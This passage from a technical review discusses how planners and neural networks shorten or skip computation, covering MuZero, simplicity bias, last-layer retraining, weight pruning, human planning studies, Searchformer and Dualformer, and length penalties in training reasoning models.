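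Whether a representation is sufficient also depends on the task. In Nim, a single bit recording whether every column of the pile sizes, written in binary, has an even number of 1s is enough to tell who wins with correct play, but not to choose a move. For example, the player to move wins from piles of 1, 2 and 4 by reducing the 4 to 3, and from piles of 1 and 2 by reducing the 2 to 1. A network trained only to predict the winner could discard the pile sizes without losing accuracy, but if a developer reused its representation to choose moves, it would lack the information needed.

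### MuZero and value equivalence

DeepMind's MuZero program, which matched AlphaZero's strength in chess, Go and shogi, plans with a task-specific representation of this kind. AlphaZero searches using the actual rules of the game, whereas MuZero learns its own model of what each move leads to. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes the three functions that make up this model. The first encodes the current position as a list of numbers. The second takes such a list and a possible move, and produces the next list and a predicted reward. The third estimates from any list how good the position is and which moves are promising. MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search over these lists.

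During training, the program follows the moves from a real game through its model. It compares the predicted rewards with the actual ones, the predicted move probabilities with the results of its search, and the predicted values with later rewards and search estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transition has no target of its own. The training score does not require the lists to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

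The theory behind such models is value equivalence. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if it gives the correct Bellman update for every pairing of a policy with a value function. The update is the expected reward from following the policy for k steps, plus the value that the function assigns to the state it reaches. When the sets are small, many inaccurate models can be value equivalent. In the queen-sacrifice example, if every policy in the set plays move A, a model can predict anything about move C. Fewer models qualify as the sets grow, until only the true dynamics remain.

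*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a variant of MuZero's training objective in these terms. "Proper" refers to the limit of infinitely many steps, where the model must give every policy in the set its true long-run value. Training on such an objective does not guarantee that the model achieves it, and He and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes.

Researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for sequences of actions with the reward those actions produced. Errors were close to zero over very short sequences and grew with length, even for the agent's own behaviour. They were also larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were poor at evaluating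 the better policies the same agents learned later.

He and colleagues also let the agents search without the policy network's priors, and replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model to isolate the model's contribution. Search with the true dynamics could find good actions, but search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did much worse than search with the true dynamics in Cart Pole. Restoring the priors helped, partly because they steered the search towards actions for which the model's predictions were more accurate.

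This protects the agent from its model's errors, but it also keeps the search close to what the agent already does. If a chess agent rarely examined a winning sacrifice because it gave the move a low prior probability, it would probably also misjudge the move when it did examine it. The experiments by He and colleagues did not include chess, where MuZero plays extremely well, so they do not establish how often this happens there.

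### Simple features and complex ones

MuZero's designers chose an objective that allows irrelevant detail to disappear. Ordinary training can also produce a network that disregards relevant information, even without a penalty on computation. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using data in which several features could each predict the right label. They counted a feature as simpler if it could separate the two classes with a boundary made of fewer straight pieces.

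In one dataset, each example had 50 coordinates. A single cut on the first coordinate separated the classes. Each of the other 49 alternated between the classes in five bands, so separating the classes with one of them took four cuts. Either kind of coordinate was enough for perfect accuracy. After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of chosen coordinates between examples, which removed any connection with the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others at once had no effect. The networks were able to learn the bands, and did so well when trained without the simple coordinate.

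The result also held for images. Each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard types of image network reached 100% accuracy using the digit, and replacing the vehicles did not change their answers. One of these types reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

In these cases the shortcut did no harm on the original test data, because the simple feature was always right. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy. The other coordinates, now with seven bands each, could still give 100%. The networks continued to use the simple coordinate and scored 94.0% to 94.9% on test data. The shortcut was thus less accurate than the alternative even on the training distribution, and the networks were not rewarded for saving computation. They likely used it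 because the better method was hard to learn, which is one of the causes of harmful skipping described earlier.

Later work supports the basic finding but narrows it. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, if some groups of examples are harder for the model than others. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were so biased towards simple functions that they failed to learn from some noisy datasets. But the bias is often useful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites evidence that strengthening it can improve performance on images, and argues that its role varies with the type of image task.

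Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a network should move from one feature to another. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule p takes L(p) bits to describe, plus an average of D(p) extra bits per example for what it fails to predict. With N examples, the best rule minimises

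L(p) + N · D(p)

A rule's description stays the same length however many examples there are, so a complicated rule becomes the better choice only when there are enough examples for its predictions to save more bits than its description adds. In Shah and colleagues' noisy data, the simple coordinate leaves 10% of the labels random, at 1 bit each, so D is 0.1 bits per example. If the rule for the bands takes 1,000 more bits to describe and predicts every label, it becomes the better choice after 1,000/0.1 = 10,000 examples. A network could therefore have enough data to learn the bands on their own but too little to learn them when the simple coordinate is also available. If the simple feature predicts every training label, D is zero and no amount of similar data will make the network switch.

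Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit in a coloured image was above or below 5. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue. They varied the size of the training dataset, found the size at which the networks began to depend more on shape than on colour, and compared it with the predicted size. They did the same for a switch from shape to watermarks, which were highly predictive but hard to learn because the networks had to memorise many patterns. Across all configurations, the predicted and measured switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

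The watermark case shows that more data does not always make a network more reliable. With enough examples, the networks stopped using the digit's shape and used the watermarks instead, which would cause errors in a new environment with different patterns. The theory also simplifies what networks do. It predicts abrupt switches between separate features, but the real networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features near the switching point.

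### Unused features and last-layer retraining

If shuffling a feature doesn't change a network's output, the network may have erased the feature or may still represent it without using it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) looked inside the network for features that seemed to be missing from its output.

Kirichenko and colleagues used stacked images similar to Shah and colleagues', with a 0 or 1 on top and a more complex picture below. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks depended entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group of test images where the halves conflicted. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the lower picture from the networks' internal features. The probe was highly accurate when the lower pictures were other digits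 or clothes, so the networks had represented these pictures without using them.

The exception was the pairing with cars and trucks, where the probe did not recover the lower picture well. The network might have erased this information, although a more powerful probe could still have recovered it. When the halves agreed in 99% of training images instead of all of them, the probe did almost as well as a network trained only on the vehicles. A few conflicting examples were therefore enough for the network to learn the harder feature.

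A similar pattern appeared in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. A network trained on data with this degree of imbalance scored 73.8% on its worst group, but 93.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. With no mismatched training images, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and may have learned much about birds from it. The stacked images gave similar results without such pretraining.

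If the information is present in the representation, the repair can be small. Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the layers that extract features and replaced the last layer, which weighs those features, with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives accuracy before and after this change on Waterbirds and three other datasets. The task in CelebA is to identify hair colour in photographs where blond men are rare, in MultiNLI to classify how two sentences are related, and in CivilComments to decide whether a comment is toxic.

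| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight each group by how common it was in training, where the shortcut usually worked. A developer who looked only at the average would have rejected the repair in all four cases.

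Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of both the original and the retraining data and found that retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the new data was better balanced. Earlier work had found improvements even when the two datasets seemed to have the same imbalance, which suggested that retraining was beneficial in itself. Some earlier methods, however, had improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the network got wrong. Last-layer retraining therefore needs both data in which the shortcut fails and a network that has already learned the alternative.

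Retraining only the last layer may still leave a network relying on misleading features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to such features. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with images whose shape and texture conflicted, a standard ImageNet network chose by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

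Recovering erased information requires a change before the point where it disappears. In the castling example, a developer has to add castling rights to the encoding and then retrain whatever uses it. For a neural network, this may mean retraining the earlier layers on cases where the missing feature matters. Retraining only the last layer would not help, because it would still receive the same input for positions that differ only in castling rights.

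### Weight pruning and particular examples

Compressing a network, for instance by pruning its weights, can also lose information. Developers often judge a compressed network by its average accuracy, which can hide changes in particular classes and images. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues looked for these changes. They trained 30 image networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning, removing weights gradually during training. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average, and the test images for which the networks' most common answer changed.

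| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing half the weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed the usual answer for more than 2,000 images. More classes improved relative to the average than declined, but the declines were larger.

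The lower rows of the table are stronger evidence than the upper ones. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as affected at the 5% significance level, which would flag about 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by chance. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision, without removing any, also changed the answer for 2,019 images but reduced accuracy by only 0.03 points. Many of the changes at light pruning may therefore involve images on which the networks were already almost evenly divided.

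The affected images were difficult even for the unpruned networks, which classified only 39.81% of a sample of them correctly. In a study, 85 participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the affected images, compared with 8.90% of the others. They also found that 43.55% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. So a changed answer is not always a mistake, but pruning did the most damage to unusual images and those that depended on small details. Heavily pruned networks were also more sensitive to blur, noise and other corruptions.

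Hooker and colleagues compared answers, so their results do not establish whether pruning removed the relevant details from the networks or left them unused. A probe on the pruned network's features could help distinguish these cases. If the details are still there, a new last layer might be enough to make use of them. Otherwise, the developer would have to restore some of the weights or retrain more of the network.

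## Planning experiments: people who prune and transformers trained to search less

In a planning experiment, researchers can calculate the best plan and check whether a person or a network missed it by cutting the search short. People already have their own ways of shortening a search, while transformers learn from shortened searches that researchers choose when they design the training data.

### People who stop at a large loss

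In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a planning task with six states, shown as boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each state to two others, and every move won or lost a fixed amount of money. The volunteers first practised until they could find their way around reliably. They then started from random states and tried to earn as much as possible in a set number of moves, from 2 to 8. With two options per move, a problem of d moves has 2^d possible sequences, so the longest problems had 256.

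Ordinary moves won or lost 20 pence, and the best ones won 140. Some moves brought a large loss of 140, 100 or 70 pence, depending on the volunteer's group. In one three-move problem, a route began with the large loss, lost another 20 pence and then won 140. The best route that avoided large losses lost 20 pence overall in every group.

| Large loss | Total through the loss | Best total avoiding it | Lost by avoiding it |
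|---|---|---|---|
| −140 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| −100 | +20 | −20 | 40 |
| −70 | +50 | −20 | 70 |

Someone who stops evaluating a sequence at its first large loss has nearly half as much to work out in this problem. In the −140 group, this rule never reduced earnings, because there was always an equally good route without a large loss. It reduced earnings in the −100 group, and reduced them more in the −70 group.

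People in all three groups behaved as if they often used the rule. Volunteers in the −70 group usually took the profitable route in the problem above, so they were not simply refusing large losses. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain that followed.

### Separating pruning from short-sightedness and loss aversion

A person might miss that gain because they rarely look far ahead, or because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Huys and colleagues tested these explanations by fitting a series of models to the volunteers' choices. Their simplest model assumes that people evaluate every sequence to the end, and it predicted 77% of choices. The next adds a probability γ of stopping after each move, so that the value of taking action a in state s is

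Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1 − γ) max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the money from the move itself, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the moves available there. The pruning model splits γ in two. It uses γ_S after a large loss and γ_G after any other move.

Suppose a person stops looking ahead after 20% of all moves. A loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 then has a value of −100 + 0.8 × 140 = 12. If the person stops after 60% of large losses but still after 20% of other moves, the value falls to −100 + 0.4 × 140 = −44. A loss of 20 followed by the same gain is worth 92 in both cases. General short-sightedness gives less weight to everything further ahead, whereas pruning specifically reduces the weight of what follows a large loss.

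Loss aversion can look the same as pruning in a single problem. If a loss of 100 is followed by a gain of 140, a person who always stops planning at the loss values the sequence at −100. So does a person who considers both moves but feels the loss as 240, since −240 + 140 = −100. When the loss is the last move, though, the first person values it at −100 and the second at −240. Huys and colleagues fitted models that gave each amount of money its own weight, and compared them using a score that penalises extra parameters. People weighed the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gain, but pruning still improved the fit after the models allowed for this. Adding loss aversion to the best model did not improve the fit.

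The best model, which predicted 91% of choices, included both kinds of stopping and an attraction to states that had usually led to money. For example, with one move left, people in one state chose to lose 20 pence instead of winning 20 about 40% of the time, apparently because the losing move normally let them reach the gain of 140.

The estimated stopping rate was higher after large losses than after other moves in 40 of the 46 volunteers. Letting the rate differ between groups did not improve the model enough to justify the extra parameters, although pruning cost the −70 group the most money. Huys and colleagues concluded that people prune by reflex. But with only 15 or 16 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference. The analysis also covered only 24 problems per person, so people might have adjusted with more practice.

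*A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) found the same pruning in 61 new volunteers. This time the large gain had about three times as much influence as the large loss, the opposite of loss aversion, so loss aversion cannot explain the pruning. But the large loss was always 140 pence, so the experiment did not test again whether people continue to prune when doing so reduces their earnings. It also did not confirm a link that Huys and colleagues had reported between pruning and mild symptoms of depression.

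### Could this pruning be rational?

Huys and colleagues measured the money people lost by pruning but not the value of the effort they saved. In *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019), Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati argue that pruning can result from weighing the value of computation. Their simulated planner keeps a rough estimate of each unfinished sequence's value and uses Russell and Wefald's principle to decide which one to extend and when to stop.

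For a sequence that currently looks worse than the best one, the expected benefit of extending it is

s[φ(D/s) − (D/s)Φ(−D/s)]

where D is how far behind the sequence is, s measures how much its estimate could change, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. Suppose s is 50 pence and each extension takes time worth 2 pence. A sequence 20 pence behind has a benefit of 11.5 pence, so the planner extends it. If its first loss were 70 pence larger, it would be 90 pence behind, with a benefit of only 0.7 pence. The planner would stop there, without any special rule about losses.

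In simulations of Huys and colleagues' task, this planner pruned more often when the loss was larger and when it could make fewer extensions. Like people, it found the best plan less often if that plan contained a large loss. But it did better than people on short problems. A two-move problem has only four sequences, which the planner could usually cover, whereas people often missed the best one if it included a large loss. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people may stop planning before they reach the limit of their capacity. The simulation behind this comparison did not test that suggestion, because it set the number of extensions at random instead of having the planner judge whether each one was worth the effort.

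The two accounts also disagree about the original data. Sezener and colleagues read the choices as showing that people prune less when it would make them miss the best plan. Huys and colleagues reproduced the same choices with one stopping rate for all groups, since a loss of 70 deters people less than a loss of 140 even if they stop there equally often. The experiment cannot easily settle this because a smaller loss both made pruning more harmful and made the branch look better. A clearer test would keep the loss the same and vary the gains that follow it. If pruning is a reflex, people should stop equally often, but if it depends on the value of planning, they should stop less often once they have learned that large gains follow.

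### When a familiar chess move blocks a better one

Chess players can also miss a good branch because another good move comes to mind first. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) describes earlier experiments by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet in which experts had to find the quickest checkmate. The experts found a familiar mate in five moves but missed an unfamiliar mate in three. They said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes stayed on the squares involved in the familiar mate. Other experts found the shorter mate when the position did not contain the familiar one.

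Sheridan and Reingold asked 17 chess experts and 17 novices to choose White's best move in several positions. In one position, a familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. Those players kept looking at the squares relevant to the familiar move, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it too. This suggests that a familiar move keeps players from finding a better one mainly when it is good enough to seem sound when they examine it, although only one position had a good familiar move.

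A value-of-computation account explains part of this, since a player who already has a winning move gains little by finding a faster win. It does not explain why experts who were trying to find a faster win kept examining the familiar one. Doing so saved them no time and kept their search on the wrong branches. But the same pattern knowledge usually helps. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* reports that experts looked at the pieces relevant to the best move more than intermediate players did, even within their first five glances.

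### Searchformer: imitating a search, then shortening it

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers on records of searches by A\* (pronounced "A star"), an algorithm that finds shortest paths. A\* keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored, and repeatedly explores the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. In a maze, the estimate is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the position and the goal. Walls can only make the real route longer, so the estimate is never too high. This makes the pruning sound, meaning that A\* can leave positions unexplored and still be guaranteed to find the shortest path.

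The main experiment used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Lehnert and colleagues ran A* on each training puzzle and converted its work into a sequence of tokens, called a trace, followed by the best plan. Each time A* adds a position to its list of positions to explore, or explores one, the trace records the position, the distance travelled and the estimated distance left. They then trained a transformer to produce the trace and the plan from the puzzle alone. Their version of A* broke ties at random, so the transformer learned to produce different traces for the same puzzle.

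To shorten the search, they had this network attempt each training puzzle 32 times. They replaced a puzzle's original trace in the training data only if the shortest attempt with an optimal plan was shorter. They then trained the network further on the new data and repeated the process with the resulting network, for three rounds in total. They called the resulting networks Searchformer.

The table gives results on 200 new puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. The last column shows the length of A*'s trace divided by the length of the network's shortest trace, averaged over the puzzles solved optimally.

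| Network | Solved | Solved optimally | A* length ÷ network length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plans alone | 90.3% | 86.8% | – |
| Imitates A* | 92.5% | 90.8% | 0.919 |
| Searchformer, round 1 | 95.5% | 93.5% | 1.062 |
| Searchformer, round 2 | 96.0% | 93.4% | 1.181 |
| Searchformer, round 3 | 95.5% | 93.7% | 1.343 |

By the third round, the traces that ended in optimal plans were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. Almost all of the improvement in accuracy came in the first round, while the traces kept getting shorter. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in total, or about six puzzles out of 200, and the starting and final accuracies each have a standard error of 1.6 points. The results are therefore better evidence that shortening the traces did no great harm on these puzzles than that it made the network more accurate.

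*Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same method on 1,000 Sokoban puzzles. The share solved optimally rose from 92.9% for the imitating network to 94.5% after three rounds, but the average trace shrank by only 9%, from 3,600 tokens to 3,283. This average includes every attempt, while the 26.8% covers only attempts that produced an optimal plan. Lehnert and colleagues had found that attempts ending in a correct but suboptimal plan had longer traces than A*'s, though such attempts made up less than 5% of the total.

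### What the optimality filter protects

Searchformer's filter compares lengths only among attempts with an optimal plan, so a wrong answer never enters the training data, however short it is. Training on the earlier reward, 1 point for a correct answer minus 0.001 per token, could favour a less accurate method. A 50-token method that is right 80% of the time would earn an average of 0.75, while a 400-token method that is always right would earn 0.6.

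But the filter checks only the plan, not the search that led to it. Suppose a network guesses instead of searching in half of its attempts, and each guess has an independent 20% chance of being optimal. About 16 of 32 attempts would be guesses, and the chance that at least one of 16 is optimal is 1 − 0.8^16, or 97%. The shortest optimal attempt would then usually be a lucky guess, and training on it would teach the network to guess more often.

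The test could miss this change because it gives the network 64 attempts per puzzle, and a network that only guessed would almost always find an optimal plan at least once. Su and colleagues also report the share of puzzles on which at least three of the 64 attempts were optimal, which rose from 84.4% to 91.4% over the three rounds. This is some evidence that the network did not come to rely on lucky guesses, but three successes in 64 is a low requirement. The share of single attempts that succeed would be more informative.

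The test puzzles also resembled the training puzzles in size and difficulty. Some A* traces for Sokoban were almost 100,000 tokens long, and Lehnert and colleagues excluded those over 10,000 tokens because of memory limits. The results therefore leave out the puzzles that needed the longest searches, where a missing branch might matter most.

Lehnert and colleagues compared trace lengths against their own version of A*, which used a simple estimate of the remaining distance. A better estimate would shorten A*'s search too, and A* would still guarantee an optimal plan as long as the estimate never exceeded the true distance. A shorter trace also does not mean less computation, since a transformer performs many calculations for each token and A* needs few for each position. They acknowledge that simple conventional programs can easily solve these puzzles, and present the work as a demonstration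 of what transformers can learn.

### Dualformer: removing parts of the trace at random

Su and colleagues' own network, Dualformer, learned from A* traces that often had parts missing. Each time a puzzle came up in training, the program randomly kept the whole trace or made one of four cuts. The mildest removed the records of A* exploring a position. The second also removed the distances, and the third also removed 30% of the remaining records. The most severe removed the whole trace and left only the plan. For mazes, training used the complete trace 45% of the time and the plan alone 5% of the time.

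The finished network can work in a slow mode, which writes a trace, or a fast mode, which gives the plan immediately. It can also choose between them. On mazes of 30 by 30 squares, again with 64 attempts each, the results were:

| Network | Solved optimally | Average trace in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on complete traces | 93.3% | 1,538 |
| Dualformer, slow | 97.6% | 854 |
| Dualformer, choosing its mode | 96.6% | 617 |
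| Dualformer, fast | 80.0% | 0 |
| Trained on plans alone | 30.0% | 0 |

Dualformer may still carry out much of the search that it omits from its traces. The mildest cut keeps every position that A* added to its list. Using only that cut and complete traces, Su and colleagues reached 97.5%, almost the full improvement, with traces of 1,183 tokens. The missing distances can often be worked out from the positions, so a network may compute them without writing them down. However, the large gap between the fast and slow modes indicates that some of the written search affects the plan.

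When Dualformer could select its own mode, it used the slow one for a larger share of its successful plans in bigger mazes and in those with more walls. This suggests that it had learned to save computation selectively, but because the figures count only successful plans, the pattern could also arise if fast attempts fail more often in difficult mazes.

It did worse on mazes unlike those it was trained on. Su and colleagues trained a version on 20-by-20 mazes in which 30% to 50% of the squares were walls, then tested the slow mode on 50 mazes at each of several densities. It optimally solved nearly all the mazes within the training range, but only 68% when walls filled 60% of the squares and none when they filled 10% or 20%. Sparse mazes have more open routes, so they should be easy to solve. Su and colleagues suspect that the network failed on them because their descriptions were shorter.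 They did not report results for a network trained on complete traces, so the failure may be unrelated to the missing steps.

They also tried random deletion on mathematics problems, with two general language models. Removing each written step with a probability of 10% raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B's most likely answer from 16.9% to 18.6%. At 40%, accuracy was 17.0%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts fell from 59.6% to 56.4%. Llama-3-8B improved slightly at every rate tested, so the safe amount of deletion depended on the model.

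### Language models that learn to skip steps

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) let language models find their own shorter solutions. They first trained each model to solve problems in a stated number of steps, then asked it to use one or two fewer. In each of five rounds, they kept the correct shorter answers, added them to the full solutions and trained again. Finally, they trained a model on the mixture without telling it how many steps to use.

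The tasks were algebra with unfamiliar symbols, addition, and following a list of turns to find the final direction. In algebra, only 8% of the first answers with one fewer step were correct, but this was enough to start the process. For addition and directions, the models at first did not use fewer steps when asked, so the researchers supplied some shortened examples.

On problems like those in training, accuracy stayed above 99% and the models used fewer steps. Llama 2's average, for instance, fell from 2.86 steps to 1.46. The next table gives accuracy on problems longer than any in training, for models trained only on full solutions and for models trained on the mixture.

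| Task and model | Longer: full only | Longer: mixture | Longest: full only | Longest: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, Llama 2 | 85.9% | 90.7% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Algebra, Phi-3-mini | 98.0% | 99.0% | 4.1% | 11.1% |
| Addition, Llama 2 | 0.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Addition, Phi-3-mini | 35.9% | 46.6% | 5.4% | 15.0% |
| Directions, Llama 2 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 42.0% | 51.8% |
| Directions, Phi-3-mini | 91.5% | 93.7% | 62.7% | 73.9% |

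The mixture improved nearly every result, although most answers to the longest algebra and addition problems were still wrong. Longer training alone does not explain the improvement. After about 1,000 training steps in both cases, Llama 2 got 56.2% of the longest direction problems right when trained on the mixture and 34.8% when trained on full solutions alone.

Even models trained only on complete solutions often skipped steps and gave wrong answers on algebra problems longer than those in training. Liu and colleagues found that the shortened answers became more accurate as the rounds went on, so practice at skipping may have taught the models which steps they could combine safely. On addition problems, for example, they learned to add several digits at once where the full solutions added one at a time.

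### What each training method selected for

None of these methods rewarded short answers that were wrong, but they differed in how strongly they favoured short answers and whether they kept long ones.

| Method | Source of shorter examples | Condition for using them | Complete examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchformer | Shortest of the network's 32 attempts | Optimal plan and a shorter trace | Replaced when a shorter one qualifies |
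| Dualformer | Random cuts to A* traces | None, but A*'s optimal plan always follows | Used 45% of the time for mazes |
| Liu and colleagues | The model's answers with one or two fewer steps | Correct answer | All kept |

Of the three methods, Searchformer's puts the most pressure on length, because each round starts from the shortest success in the previous one. It is therefore the most likely to select omissions that succeeded by luck. Dualformer's cuts do not depend on whether the network can manage without the missing part, so they cannot favour lucky attempts, but they can remove something the plan depends on. Liu and colleagues' models could also benefit from luck, but their training data always included the full solution to the same problem.

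Keeping complete examples in the training data also makes mistakes easier to correct. A user who suspects that Dualformer has missed a route can switch it to slow mode. Searchformer has no such setting, so a developer might have to retrain it on longer traces.

All three methods evaluate a shortened example by the problem it came from. If a branch did not affect the plan in one Sokoban puzzle, a trace without it is a good example for that puzzle, but a network that learns to omit similar branches may need one in another puzzle. People's pruning is harder to assess, because the volunteers may have formed the habit earlier, in situations where large losses were rarely worth accepting.

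## Training experiments: language models rewarded for shorter reasoning

Searchformer's training compared lengths only among attempts that had found an optimal plan. Developers of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, often include length in the reward. This makes the reward a trade-off between brevity and accuracy.

### How a length penalty can favour a worse method

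With the length penalty described earlier, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct answer earns

1 − γ × tokens

where γ is the penalty per token. A method that writes L tokens and is right with probability p therefore earns p(1 − γL) on average. The table compares two methods for the same kind of question.

| Penalty per token | 4,000 tokens, right 90% of the time | 800 tokens, right 60% of the time |
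|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.54 | 0.552 |
| 0.00005 | 0.72 | 0.576 |

The larger penalty favours the short method, although that method gets four times as many questions wrong. The two methods receive the same reward when γ is about 0.000096, so a small change around that value reverses which one training favours. By the earlier test, the short method is a harmful shortcut unless saving 3,200 tokens is worth more than 0.3 of a correct answer.

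Hard questions tend to have a lower break-even point because they need longer working. If a 12,000-token method is right 30% of the time on a hard question and a 3,000-token method is right 10% of the time, training favours the short method once γ exceeds 0.000061. A penalty of 0.00008 would therefore preserve the careful method on the first kind of question but remove it on the hard one. At 0.0001, a correct 12,000-token answer receives a reward of −0.2, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer.

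### How training compares answers

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model answers the same question several times, producing a group of answers. The training program calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and usually dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

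When every answer in a group is correct, as often happens on easy questions, the rewards differ only because of length, and this division cancels out γ. Four correct answers of 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,200 tokens have advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the penalty is large or tiny. Lowering γ to protect accuracy therefore changes the balance between accuracy and brevity only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

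A shortcut that rarely fails will often produce no failures in such groups. If it gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no failure, and this rises to 92% if it fails 1% of the time. In those groups, training rewards the shorter answers and nothing counts against the shortcut. A failure counts heavily in the groups where it occurs, though, so training may still discourage the shortcut overall.

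Penalties can also reinforce wrong answers when overlong answers score even lower. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave a correct answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an answer that ran past the length limit −1. If six of eight answers run over, one is wrong and one is right, the average score is −0.625. The wrong answer scores above this average, which gives it a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. Tan and colleagues prevented this by adjusting the advantages so that they were always positive for correct answers and never positive for wrong ones.

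### Dropping the reasoning block without a length penalty

Reinforcement learning can remove written reasoning even when the reward has no term for length. In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 4 to 12 billion weights under two format rules. The strict rule required a marked block of reasoning followed by a marked answer. The flexible rule also accepted responses that alternated between reasoning and answers or contained only an answer block. Responses gained 3 points for a valid format and lost 4 for an invalid one, and they gained 3 for a right answer and lost 5 for a wrong one.

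In every run under the flexible rule, the model ended up writing only the answer block. Sanyal and colleagues had expected it to reason at length on hard problems and skip the reasoning on easy ones. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (a set of school-level word problems) and the average change across GSM8K and three other tests, which covered programming, logical reading and planning.

| Model | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, flexible | Average change, four tests (points) |
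|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 72.4% | 73.1% | −2.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 92.4% | 85.5% | −4.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86.2% | 82.9% | −4.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 89.5% | 84.8% | −2.5 |
| Yi 6B | 85.1% | 83.8% | −3.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 94.6% | 86.4% | −5.3 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 24 comparisons. It rose by less than one point for Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K, Qwen-2.5 7B on programming and Ministral 8B on planning.

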